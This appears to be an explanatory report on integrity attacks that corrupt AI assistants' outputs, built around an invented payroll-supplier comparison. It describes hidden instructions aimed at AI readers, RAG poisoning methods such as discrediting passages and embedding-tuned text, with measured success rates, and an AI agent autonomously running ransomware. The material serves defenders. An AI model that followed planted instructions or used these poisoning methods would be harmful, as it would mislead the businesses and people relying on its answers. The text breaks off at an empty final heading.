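# Integrity attacks on AI outputs: how manipulated inputs corrupt the information businesses decide on

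## What is an integrity attack on an AI system?

An integrity attack on an AI system is deliberate interference that makes the system produce output serving the attacker instead of the system's intended purpose. Businesses use AI systems to compare suppliers, screen job applicants, assess credit and summarise markets, and each use gives somebody a reason to interfere, such as a supplier who wants a contract or an applicant who wants a loan. During an attack, the system keeps producing answers as usual, and the business bases its decision on a wrong one.

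The term comes from information security, which has three classic goals, confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. The U.S. Code defines all three for federal agencies, and the definitions fit companies just as well. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, and it fails when an outsider uses a stolen password to download a firm's salary records. Integrity means guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and it fails when someone changes a supplier's bank details in the accounts so that the next payment goes to a thief. Availability means timely and reliable access to information, and it fails when the payroll software is down on the day wages are due.

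Integrity can also fail without an attacker. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a European Union training course for data protection staff, counts accidental as well as malicious alteration, so a clerk who mistypes the bank details also damages integrity. The chapter also requires information to remain reliable for its intended use, which matters a good deal when a machine reads it.

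### The payroll example

We will use one invented example throughout. A mid-sized firm wants to outsource its payroll. An employee asks the firm's AI assistant to compare three suppliers, A, B and C, on price, security and reliability, and to recommend one. B should win on the merits, but C is willing to cheat to get the contract.

If C succeeds, nothing alerts the firm. It signs a contract with the wrong company, pays more than it had to, and gives that company the salary and bank details of its whole staff.

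### From data to decision

The assistant's answer has a long history before the employee reads it, and most of that history is invisible from the employee's chair.

The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. Developers commonly gather the training text from a wide range of internet sources, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), their catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers then adjust the model with much smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. The resulting model is a very large collection of numbers. After this training, anything it can produce about suppliers A, B and C comes from pages that mentioned them.

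Instructions come next. The firm or the assistant's vendor places a standing text, called the system prompt, before every conversation. It might tell the assistant to be concise and to apply the firm's purchasing criteria. The employee's question follows the system prompt.

The model's training text is out of date and does not include the firm's own files, so many business assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant documents and the model answers from them. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an online guide from a non-profit software security community, lists five stages. The system collects source documents, splits them into indexed chunks, fetches the chunks that best match a query, adds them to the model's prompt, and has the model write an answer. In the payroll case, the chunks might come from the three bids, some old emails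 and a few review sites. The guide calls retrieval a "second, mostly invisible input channel" because the model receives these chunks along with the employee's question, but the employee sees only the question.

Many assistants also have saved memory. They store a fact or preference from one conversation, for instance that the firm wants suppliers with a local office, and insert it into later ones.

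An AI agent is an assistant that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal. Its software repeatedly sends the model a prompt, reads the output to choose a function, runs that function and puts the result into the next prompt. A payroll agent might search the web for reviews, open each supplier's price page and work out the yearly cost in a spreadsheet, using each result in the next step. OWASP AI Exchange treats agency as a matter of degree, from a camera that opens a door to a system that plans and acts in a loop with no human in between.

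Finally, the output, here a comparison table with a recommendation, reaches its user. This may be a purchasing manager who acts on the recommendation or a program that takes the recommended name and drafts the contract.

The system prompt, the question, the documents, the memories and the tool results all reach the model as text, and no separate channel marks which parts are instructions and which are information. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security weaknesses in LLM applications to this. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website passes what a visitor types to its database and the database runs part of it as a command. The equivalent in an AI assistant is indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a supplier's brochure, as if its user had given them.

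Older kinds of business AI have a shorter path from input to output. A credit-scoring model, for example, learns from records of past loans and scores new applications. Vassilev and colleagues call such systems predictive AI, as opposed to generative AI like the payroll assistant, and wrote in 2025 that they still made up most industrial applications. A predictive model has no written instructions to override, so an attacker manipulates the records it learns from or the details of a loan application. In a hypothetical case from OWASP's 2023 list of ten machine learning security risks, an attacker feeds a lender's system false reports that high-risk applicants were approved in the past. The lender updates the model on those reports, which makes the attacker's own application more likely to be approved.

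### Where an attacker can enter

Supplier C could break into the firm's document store and raise the price in B's bid. This is tampering, which means changing data or a system without permission. C could instead publish misleading material on its own website, expecting purchasing assistants to read it. This is planted content, and C needs nobody's permission to publish it. C also doesn't have to breach the firm's security, because the assistant fetches web pages as part of its normal work.

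The table shows what each route would look like at each stage of the payroll comparison.

| Stage | Tampering | Planted content |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | C breaks into a developer's data set and alters it | C spreads false claims on public pages that a developer later collects |
| Model | C alters the model's parameters or swaps the file | No direct equivalent, though a dishonest seller can offer a model built to misbehave |
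| Instructions | C gets into the assistant's settings and edits the system prompt | None: outsiders have no permitted way to write here |
| Retrieved documents | C changes B's bid in the firm's files | C puts misleading text into its own bid or website |
| Saved memory | C takes over an employee's account and edits the stored notes | C sends a document that leads the assistant to save a false preference |
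| Tools | C breaks into a price database that the agent queries | C posts misleading material on an open forum that the agent searches |
| Output | Someone between the model and the firm rewrites the answer | None |
| Decision | C breaks into the purchasing software and changes the approved supplier | None |

Planted content can enter an AI system at any stage where the system is designed to read text from outsiders, and the assistant needs those stages to be useful. A firm could prevent this by blocking the assistant from reading anything from outside, but then the assistant could not compare suppliers.

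Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control. For generative AI, they list control of training data, control of the model, the ability to send queries, and "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model takes in while running. Supplier C has resource control before it does anything wrong, because the firm invited it to submit a bid, but it would have to steal or buy most of the other capabilities.

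When a firm rents a hosted model, it shares responsibility for these stages with the provider. OWASP AI Exchange notes that the provider operates the model, but the customer still has to secure its prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and handling of output. The firm is therefore responsible for securing the retrieved bid, which is C's easiest route of attack.

The line between planted content and ordinary marketing is not sharp. If C's website calls C the leading payroll provider and the assistant repeats the claim, the assistant has misjudged an advertisement, and few people would call that an attack. If the same page contains text that is hidden from human visitors and tells any AI reader to rank C first, the intent is clear. Many cases fall in between, such as a "neutral" comparison site that C secretly owns and writes in a style that assistants tend to pick up. Such material counts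 as an attack if it misleads and its author put it there for an AI system to read. The firm can check the facts fairly easily, but proving what C intended is harder.

### NIST's definition

Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation in predictive AI as deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that match the adversary's objective. Their definition for generative AI is nearly the same, with "output" in place of "predictions". They add that because users and businesses rely on generative AI for tasks such as research, an attacker can "weaponize the trust that these users place in GenAI systems".

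Under this definition, an integrity attack must produce output that is both wrong for the system's purpose and useful to the attacker. Suppose C's bid contained something that made the assistant return gibberish whenever anyone asked about payroll. The firm would lose the use of its assistant, and C would be no closer to the contract. Vassilev and colleagues would class that as an availability breakdown. OWASP AI Exchange makes a similar distinction between attackers who want to "deceive" and attackers who want to "disrupt", even though the model behaves in an unwanted way in both cases.

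It follows that the technique alone does not settle what kind of attack has taken place. In the NIST catalogue indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy alike, since one hidden instruction may set the model to work on a pointless task, another may praise C, and a third may leak the firm's emails. (The catalogue also has a separate category for misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what a generative system may produce.)

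Integrity attacks through planted material are often hard to notice. Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations in which researchers made systems summarise sources incorrectly, give answers the attacker had specified, or hide certain sources from the user. They list recommending fraudulent products as one possible use. Hiding a source may suit C best, because a comparison that leaves out C's data breach of two years ago contains no false sentence for a careful manager to catch.

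*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity more narrowly, as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification of the AI system. This definition would leave out cases where an unmodified assistant reads a bad web page.

### Why a wrong answer may be wrong

Suppose the assistant recommends C. The manager cannot tell from the text alone how the assistant reached that recommendation, and it could have done so in at least three ways.

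The model may have made its own error without any attack, such as misreading a fee table or inventing a discount that C never offered. Vassilev and colleagues exclude this kind of inaccuracy from their catalogue, which covers only adversarial causes. The harm to the firm may be identical, but an attacker pushes the results in the same direction every time, while the model's own errors should favour A and B about as often as C across many comparisons, unless the model is biased.

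Someone may also change the answer after the model writes it, so that the model recommends B but the firm receives C. OWASP uses the term "output integrity attack" only for this case. In its example, an attacker alters the results of a hospital's diagnostic model and patients get the wrong treatment. In current systems, such a change would likely happen at a relay, or API router, which passes requests to one or more model providers. Firms use relays to cut costs or to reach several models through one connection. A relay has to decrypt the traffic to do its work, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the agent receiving a response cannot tell whether it is the provider's original or a substitute.

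Some relays abuse this position. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues of 428 relays on sale in public markets. Of these, 9 (about 2 per cent) injected code into responses and 17 (about 4 per cent) used login credentials that the researchers had left as bait. Luo and colleagues propose that the model provider cryptographically sign the parts of a response that an agent will act on, so that the firm's software can check them on arrival. In their tests, this stopped every altered response and rejected no unaltered ones.

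The remaining possibility is manipulated input. The model worked as designed and nobody altered its answer in transit, but it recommended C because C had shaped what it learned, retrieved or remembered. A provider's signature would not help here, because the model did write the recommendation and the signature would be valid. The rest of this report is mainly about manipulated inputs, and "integrity attack" without further qualification refers to them.

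## How does corrupting information differ from a ransomware attack?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can charge for unlocking them. Many firms have this attack in mind when they make backups and rehearse for an emergency. In the payroll example, by contrast, supplier C needs the firm to carry on as normal.

### How a ransomware attack runs

Ransomware attackers first need access to a company's systems. The security company Sophos commissioned a survey of 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. In *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), respondents blamed malicious email for 26 per cent of attacks, phishing (tricking someone into giving away a password, for instance) for 24 per cent, compromised login details for 23 per cent and software flaws for 18 per cent. Attackers can also buy access from brokers who specialise in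 break-ins. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

Ransomware attacks are also silent at first. Once inside, the attackers move from one machine to the next, often with the same remote-access tools that the firm's IT staff use. Many groups search in detail for the most valuable systems and files, which often blends into normal IT activity, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* (2025).

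Then the attackers encrypt the files. Their program typically scrambles each file with a secret key, then scrambles that key with a "public" key. Unscrambling it takes the matching private key, which only the attackers hold. The files are still on the firm's disks, but nobody at the firm can open them. In Sophos's survey, attackers encrypted files in 56 per cent of attacks, and firms stopped another 41 per cent before any encryption.

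A ransom note includes instructions for contacting the attacker. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) draws on reports that financial institutions filed with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. Where those reports named a contact channel, it was usually a website on Tor, an anonymising network. Bitcoin was used for 97 per cent of the reported payments. Some attackers asked for more money after the first payment. The median demand in Sophos's survey was $698,000, and about half of the victims who paid got a discount.

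To recover, the firm removes the intruders and restores its files from backups, or pays the attackers for the decryption key. In Sophos's survey, 66 per cent of organisations whose data was encrypted used backups and 48 per cent paid; some did both. Only 2 per cent got nothing back. Across the whole survey, 55 per cent had fully recovered within a week and 83 per cent within a month.

### How silent corruption compares

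Silent corruption here means an integrity attack that nobody notices while it is going on.

| | Ransomware | Silent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Hidden at first, then obvious, because the attackers must announce themselves to get paid | Hidden throughout, because the system keeps answering |
| Time to discovery | The ransom note ends the wait, if nobody has noticed earlier | No natural end: it lasts until someone checks an answer against the facts |
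| Access needed | Enough control of the victim's machines to overwrite files | A break-in for tampering, but only the right to publish or send something for planted content |
| Source of profit | The victim's payment | The wrong decision itself, such as a contract or a loan |
| Ordinary recovery | Restore the files from backup or buy the key | Correct the data, then find and revisit the decisions that relied on it |

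If a gang encrypts the firm's files in the week the firm is choosing a payroll supplier, the purchasing manager gets no comparison of the bids and postpones the decision. If supplier C instead plants misleading text in its bid, the manager gets a tidy comparison on time and signs a contract based on it.

Backups also help less. A backup made after someone alters B's price contains the altered price. If the misleading text is on C's own website, the firm has no earlier version to restore, because the page was never its data. Even if the firm repairs all the data, the signed contract remains in place, and the firm has to undo such decisions separately.

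### Ransomware also alters and steals data

The contrast is less clean than it looks in the table, because encryption changes data too. NIST treats ransomware as a data integrity problem in a series of practice guides. Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues (2020) call ransomware "one variant of a data integrity attack" in *Data Integrity*, the volume on detection and response. The companion volume on protection, *Data Integrity* (SP 1800-25), also has ransomware in its full title.

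Ransomware is an attack on integrity, since integrity covers any improper change to information. For business decisions, though, it matters whether the altered data still looks usable. A price list with one altered figure can lead a manager to the wrong supplier, but an encrypted list cannot, because nobody can read it. Cawthra and colleagues also point out that files "inexplicably becoming encrypted" give a firm the chance to detect the attack immediately.

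Many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it, which is an attack on confidentiality. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, saw data theft in 76 per cent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 (*Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026). Sophos's figure is much lower, with both encryption and theft in 16 per cent of attacks. Sophos's survey includes attacks that firms stopped early, while Coveware sees cases in which the victim needed help, and much of Coveware's caseload came from groups that concentrate on theft.

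Some ransomware gangs steal data without encrypting it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) describes such attacks by Qilin and The Gentlemen, the two most active groups. A researcher at Nord Security told the magazine that stealing data is faster and simpler than encrypting it, so one group can hit many victims at once.

Backups don't protect a victim against a threat to publish stolen data. The victim can only pay for a promise, which the criminals may not keep. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised paying victims it would delete. Still, theft for extortion is like encryption in that the criminals have to tell the victim about it before they can make any money.

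### ENCFORGE, ransomware aimed at AI systems

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described ENCFORGE, ransomware that targets the files AI systems run on. Its operator, which Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, appears to be an AI agent that carries out intrusions largely by itself. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent got in through Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models. An old version of Langflow let anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. After its first attempt to fetch ENCFORGE failed, the agent wrote and revised six scripts in under five and a half minutes until it could run the ransomware on the underlying machine.

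ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types, including model files, training sets and the vector indexes that a retrieval-augmented assistant searches for relevant documents. Many kinds of ransomware would encrypt some of these files without singling them out, but ENCFORGE's built-in help text gives two AI model formats as examples of file types an operator might add to the list. Clark reasonably takes this as a sign that the program's makers had AI systems in mind.

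The Hacker News (2026) notes that Sysdig disclosed a single observed session. The agent launched a live encryption run and then counted the locked files, but Sysdig did not publish the count, so how much the agent encrypted is unknown. The evidence therefore establishes only an attempt against one unnamed organisation.

Clark estimates that rebuilding one production model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000 in computing and engineering time, and more if the attack also destroys the training data. Sysdig sells security tools for this kind of infrastructure, and the estimate assumes that the firm has no usable copy. Clark writes that victims cannot restore encrypted models, yet also recommends keeping offline copies, which would let them do so. The main difficulty is the copy's age. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* explains that the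 last clean copy may lack weeks or months of further training. A firm that rents a hosted model doesn't store the model file, but it may well have its own vector index to lose.

ENCFORGE attacks availability. If it encrypted the model behind the payroll assistant, the model would not load and the employee would get an error message. If it encrypted only the index, the assistant could not fetch the three bids. A badly built assistant might answer poorly without them, but the attack would not push its answer towards C. The program also has no networking code for stealing data, so the operator's only leverage is the locked files.

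The agent's final script gave it permission to write anywhere on the machine's disk. An intruder with that permission could leave every file readable and change a few supplier records in the index instead. The assistant would keep running, and no ransom note would alert anyone.

### Which costs more?

Either attack can be the more expensive one, depending mostly on how long it lasts. Take a wholesaler whose AI assistant supports 40 purchasing decisions a day. Someone corrupts the supplier data, which changes 5 per cent of the decisions for the worse, and each bad decision costs $2,000. The corruption lasts 90 days:

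40 decisions × 90 days × 5% × $2,000 = $360,000

Now suppose that ransomware stops the same firm's work for six days, at $60,000 a day:

6 days × $60,000 = $360,000

All these inputs are invented and chosen to give equal totals. The outage total is at least realistic. In Sophos's survey, the median cost of recovering from ransomware was $375,000, counting downtime, staff time and lost opportunities but not the ransom. The mean was $1.7 million because a few attacks were very expensive. A similar survey could not provide a reliable figure for the corruption total, since a firm that never noticed the problem cannot report what it cost.

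The corruption costs $4,000 a day and the outage costs $60,000, so the total losses are equal only because the corruption lasts 15 times as long. If the wholesaler discovers the corruption on day 10, the loss is 40 × 10 × 5% × $2,000 = $40,000, a ninth of the original figure. A firm can therefore save a lot of money by regularly checking a sample of its assistant's answers, even if it cannot prevent the attack. Early discovery doesn't reduce the loss from an outage in the same way, because everyone knows about the outage on the first morning.

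The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the corruption changes only 1 per cent of decisions, the 90-day loss falls to $72,000. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the clean-up. After 90 days the firm has made 3,600 decisions, of which 180 were bad, and it doesn't know which. If it has to review all 3,600 at $100 each, that adds $360,000.

Daily averages also suit some businesses better than others. The firm in the payroll example makes one large decision and lives with it for years, so a check that starts the week after it signs the contract comes too late to prevent the loss.

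### The forecast that data manipulation would come next

For more than a decade, officials and security companies have expected attackers to turn to corrupting data. In September 2015 James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, sent a House of Representatives committee a written statement, *Worldwide Cyber Threats*. Clapper (2015) wrote that public discussion had concentrated on confidentiality and availability, but that in future "we might also see more" operations that change information to make it unreliable. He expected officials, executives and investors to make worse decisions if they could not trust what they read. Clapper was more confident when speaking to the committee, and Defense Daily reported that he told members "I believe we'll see more". Admiral Michael Rogers, who ran the National Security Agency, backed the warning, according to Privacy International's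 *US intelligence chiefs warn of new data manipulation cyber threat*.

Later writers did not hedge. In 2019 Dixon and Eagan, in *3 ways AI will change the nature of cyber attacks*, wrote that a new class of stealthy attackers aimed to change data rather than steal it. Two years later Lou Steinberg, the founder of a cybersecurity research lab, called attacks on data integrity "the next frontier in cyber warfare" in InvestmentNews' *How hackers will use killer data* (2021). His main evidence was a 2019 experiment in which researchers in Israel used AI to add signs of cancer to CT scans or remove them. Radiologists misdiagnosed the altered scans more than 95 per cent of the time. The experiment showed that the attack could work, but not that anyone was carrying it out. Eagan was chief executive of the security company Darktrace at the time, so both forecasts came from people with a commercial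 interest in selling protection.

Attacks on information that people rely on predate the use of language models in business. In April 2013, hijackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices dropped within minutes, briefly cutting about $136 billion from the value of the S&P 500, and recovered almost as fast once the agency denied the story. Some of the selling probably came from trading programs that react to news automatically. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and there is no good evidence that it made money from the fall.

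The other case was a theft in February 2016, when thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent false payment orders in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders totalled nearly $1 billion, and $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. Malicious software at the central bank deleted records of the orders and interfered with the printed confirmations, which kept staff from noticing long enough for the thieves to move the money. Other banks and the Federal Reserve stopped most of the remaining orders, in one case after someone queried a misspelt recipient name.

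The theft took place five months after Clapper's statement and fits it rather well. Clapper had said that attacks on integrity would have to get past existing checks, such as market monitoring and clearing in finance, a caveat that the later forecasts left out. Those checks limited the damage in Bangladesh, and a denial limited it in 2013. The hijackers wanted attention, and the thieves altered records to cover a bank robbery, so neither case was a long campaign to quietly worsen someone's decisions.

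Extortion, meanwhile, grew into an industry. FinCEN counted about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments in 2023, the highest yearly total in its records, and $734 million in 2024. These figures come from reports by financial institutions and include some attempted payments. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency worldwide, found about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more. Gangs listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The gangs compile these lists themselves and sometimes add old cases, so the count is rough.

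Clapper's written forecast, with its phrase "might also see more", was so cautious that almost any outcome would be consistent with it. The stronger forecast, that manipulation would be the next great wave, has not come true for ordinary crime as of late 2026. That conclusion is open to some doubt, because extortionists publicise their victims, while successful silent attacks don't show up in any statistics. The known record must therefore undercount corruption by an unknown amount.

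### Why criminals have preferred extortion

An extortionist doesn't need to understand the victim's business, because the owner of the files decides what they are worth. Check Point, the security company that counted 2,830 victims, found that gangs choose victims mostly because they are easy to reach. To profit from corrupted data, an attacker has to know which decision a given record affects, how to change that record plausibly, and how to benefit from the result. A gang that breaks into a wholesaler gains little by redirecting the wholesaler's orders unless the gang also owns a supplier.

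Another problem with owning a supplier is that the money can be traced to the attacker, because the payroll contract has C's name on it, whereas a ransom goes to an anonymous bitcoin address. C also has to keep the deception going while it waits for its profit, but a ransomware gang can leave once it has been paid.

Extortion is also easy to organise on a large scale. Brokers sell access to victims' networks, a central group supplies the software and the brand, and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this share is usually 70 to 80 per cent, and that one ransomware group, The Gentlemen, lured affiliates away from another, Qilin, by offering 90. A scheme to corrupt purchasing data would need fresh planning for each victim.

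Criminals use false information when it leads directly to a payment. A common example is a fake notice that a supplier has changed its bank details, but the deception lasts only until the real supplier asks for its money.

### What could change the preference

Fewer extortion victims are paying. Chainalysis estimates that 28 per cent paid in 2025, the lowest rate it has recorded. Its researchers credit better incident response and regulatory pressure against paying, while outside experts told The Record that companies have learned that criminals often break their promises. By the third quarter of 2026, fewer than one in four of Coveware's cases ended in payment. For cases in which attackers stole data without encrypting it, the payment rate had fallen to 15 per cent in the second quarter.

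The Cl0p gang's large data thefts show the decline. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) puts the payment rate in Cl0p's first such campaign, in 2021, at close to 25 per cent. According to Veeam, the backup company that owns Coveware, close to 20 per cent of victims paid in an early 2023 campaign, about 2.5 per cent in another campaign a few months later, and none in a 2024 campaign.

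Lower payment rates don't necessarily push gangs towards corrupting data, however. Gangs can use the skills they already have to attack more victims or go back to encryption. Total payments barely moved in 2025, while the number of claimed attacks rose by half. Veeam notes that Akira and Qilin, the groups gaining ground in late 2025, were the ones still making encryption their priority.

An attacker could also combine the two. Steinberg imagined a hacker who alters some of a hospital's scans and demands payment for saying which ones. The hacker would not have to find a use for the corrupted data, because the victim would pay directly, as in a ransomware attack. But the demand would reveal the tampering, and the hospital could compare its scans with older backups. The hospital would also have little reason to trust the list it bought, given what police found at LockBit.

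AI may matter more, because it reduces two of the obstacles that have limited data corruption. The first is the effort needed to understand a victim. Dixon and Eagan predicted in 2019 that malicious AI would quickly work out which of a company's data sets were valuable. JADEPUFFER's intrusions suggest that agents can now do much of an attacker's technical work. An agent that can read a firm's purchasing records could also work out which figure to change, though nobody has reported JADEPUFFER doing this.

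Access also costs less, because an attacker who plants content doesn't need to break in or even buy a $439 login. One misleading page can reach many firms' AI assistants at once, which gives the attacker some of the scale that extortion already offers.

Suppliers, job applicants and borrowers are better placed than ransomware gangs to corrupt the information a business relies on, because they already know which decision to influence and gain directly if it goes their way. Supplier C would never have considered encrypting the firm's files, because a firm in the middle of an outage doesn't sign payroll contracts. It could either compete honestly or add a few misleading lines to a bid it was going to submit anyway.

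## How can planted documents change what an AI assistant reports?

Supplier C's misleading lines have no effect unless the firm's assistant retrieves them and its model uses them. An assistant built on retrieval-augmented generation reads only a few passages per question, however large its document store, so C has to get its text into those passages.

### How the assistant chooses what to read

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model. This is a neural network that turns text into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. Training gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. "Monthly payroll fee" and "what we charge to run your salaries" should have similar vectors, although they share no words.

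When the employee asks a question, the software turns it into a vector q in the same way and compares q with the vector d of each passage. The most common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so a vector can't score higher just for being long. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match. With vectors of only two numbers, q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3) give (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, while d = (4, −3) gives 0.

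The software then copies the highest-scoring passages, often three to five, into the model's prompt. The model answers from those passages and the question. The score measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

### Two conditions for a planted document

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The software has to retrieve it for the target question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. As a rough formula:

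success rate ≈ share of questions for which the software retrieves the document × share of those in which the document changes the answer

Suppose the firm's store holds 10,000 documents, each short enough to count as one passage, and k is 5. The store includes the three bids and some web pages the firm has collected. C planted three of the passages. The employee asks which payroll supplier is most reliable, and the software ranks the passages as follows (the scores are invented).

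| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Does the model read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted: C's website | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | Planted: a comparison site that C secretly owns | 0.89 | Yes |
| 3 | B's bid | 0.86 | Yes |
| 4 | Planted: C's bid | 0.85 | Yes |
| 5 | A's bid | 0.82 | Yes |
| 6 | Independent review reporting C's outages | 0.80 | No |
| 7 | Email from a customer who is happy with B | 0.77 | No |
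| 8 | Trade article on all three suppliers | 0.74 | No |

C's passages make up 3 / 10,000 = 0.03 per cent of the store but 3 / 5 = 60 per cent of the passages the model receives. If the firm added 990,000 documents on other subjects, C's share of the store would fall to 0.0003 per cent, but its share of the model's passages would stay at 60 per cent, because unrelated documents such as a holiday policy wouldn't score high enough to reach the top five. Only documents that score higher than C's for this question would reduce that share.

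The planted passages have also displaced the review of C's outages, which would otherwise have ranked third. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats this displacement as a harm in itself, because genuine evidence can disappear before the model follows any malicious instruction.

Zou and colleagues measured how the attack's success rate changes with the share of the context that is planted. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the attack succeeded 48 per cent of the time when one of the five retrieved passages was planted, 84 per cent with three and 100 per cent with five. C's three passages would correspond to the 84 per cent figure, though recommending a supplier takes more judgement than answering a quiz question with one right answer.

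### PoisonedRAG, the founding experiment

Those figures come from the first systematic attack of this kind. In its main version, the attacker could only add a few texts to the document store, and could not see the store or send queries to the retrieval software or the model.

For each target question, the researchers chose a wrong answer and had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting it. They checked that a model reading only that passage gave the wrong answer, and generated a new passage if it did not. This took one to three tries on average. To get the passage retrieved, they put the target question at the front, which made the passage more similar to the question.

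Researchers chose 100 target questions for each of three text collections and planted five passages per question. Two collections were built from Wikipedia (2.7 million and 5.2 million texts) and one from web pages (8.8 million). The system retrieved five passages at a time. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97 per cent of the questions in the smaller Wikipedia collection, 99 per cent in the larger one and 91 per cent in the web collection. Seven other models, including GPT-4, had success rates between 88 and 98 per cent.

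Two variants show that both conditions are necessary. When the researchers planted only copies of the question, the software retrieved them every time, but on the smallest store the model gave the wrong answer for 3 per cent of questions. When they planted the false passage without the question in front of it, the software retrieved fewer than half of the planted texts and the attack's success rate fell to 69 per cent.

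The headline figures have two weaknesses. The smaller one is that the automatic scoring counted any answer containing the attacker's words as a success, including one in which GPT-4 placed the false claim in an alternate universe and then gave the true answer. Human checking lowered GPT-4's figure on the smallest store only from 97 to 92 per cent. The bigger weakness is that the test planted five passages and gave the model only five to read, so the model usually saw nothing but false documents and had little to weigh them against.

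*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the same objection and says that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. That is slightly too strong, because a single planted passage succeeded 48 per cent of the time. But the other four passages retrieved with it did not necessarily all contain the correct answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined the same question set and found that the software usually retrieved only one text with the correct answer. The planted passage was therefore often competing with only one correct text.

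### Tests on newer models and a company's documents

Zhang and colleagues repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with GPT-4o-mini, and its success rate on that question set fell from 97 to 62 per cent. They attribute the drop mainly to the change of model.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, ran a test that was harder for the attacker, with one planted passage among ten retrieved. The test used GPT-5-mini, a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and 921 questions for which the software could find correct evidence. Korn compared a plain false passage with one that follows the method of *Practical Poisoning Attacks*. The second kind begins with the target question and is written to discredit competing passages, presenting the correct answer as an outdated error and the false one as the latest information.

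Korn tried both on four system designs. The table gives success rates for questions that each system answered correctly when nobody attacked it.

| System design | Plain false passage | Passage that discredits other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: retrieve once, then answer | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent: the model runs its own searches | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate: one copy of the model per passage, then discussion | 28.0% | 45.5% |
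| Recursive: the model writes code to compare about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The two conditions explain the first row. The standard system retrieved the plain passage for about 61.5 per cent of questions, and the passage changed 49.3 per cent of the answers when retrieved, or about 30 per cent of all answers (0.615 × 0.493). The system retrieved the discrediting passage practically every time, and it changed 81.9 per cent of the answers. Better retrieval accounts for some of the gap, but the discrediting passage also changed answers far more often once retrieved.

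The recursive design did best, perhaps because it compares evidence more carefully, or perhaps because one false passage among 2,600 has less influence than one among ten. Korn's experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The debate design has a drawback that the table does not show, which is that it gave no definite answer to 41.4 per cent of questions even without an attack.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) used 156,777 documents from a large network security vendor, which are closer to a company's own files than Wikipedia is. Planted texts that Thornton had tuned for a different collection never appeared in the results, while texts tuned with the vendor system's own embedding model appeared every time, in first or second place. This part of the study covered only three scenarios, but it suggests that an attacker gains a lot from knowing which embedding model a firm uses. Some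 systems use publicly available models, which an attacker can download and practise on.

In a separate test, Thornton gave five models a mix of five harmless documents and two planted ones containing dangerous technical advice. Across 15 scenarios per model, the advice appeared in GPT-5.3's answers in 7 (46.7 per cent) and in Llama 4's in 14 (93.3 per cent). The scoring looked for matching text, so an answer that quoted the advice to warn against it could count as a successful attack. When another model rated how unsafe the answers were, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 6.7 per cent.

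Most of these experiments insert finished passages straight into the index. *Confundo* (2026) argues that real systems do not index documents verbatim, so laboratory tests may misjudge the risk. For instance, if the software splits C's page between the copied question and the false claim, it may retrieve only the half with the question. An attacker who expects this can write text that still works after splitting.

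### False content and hidden instructions

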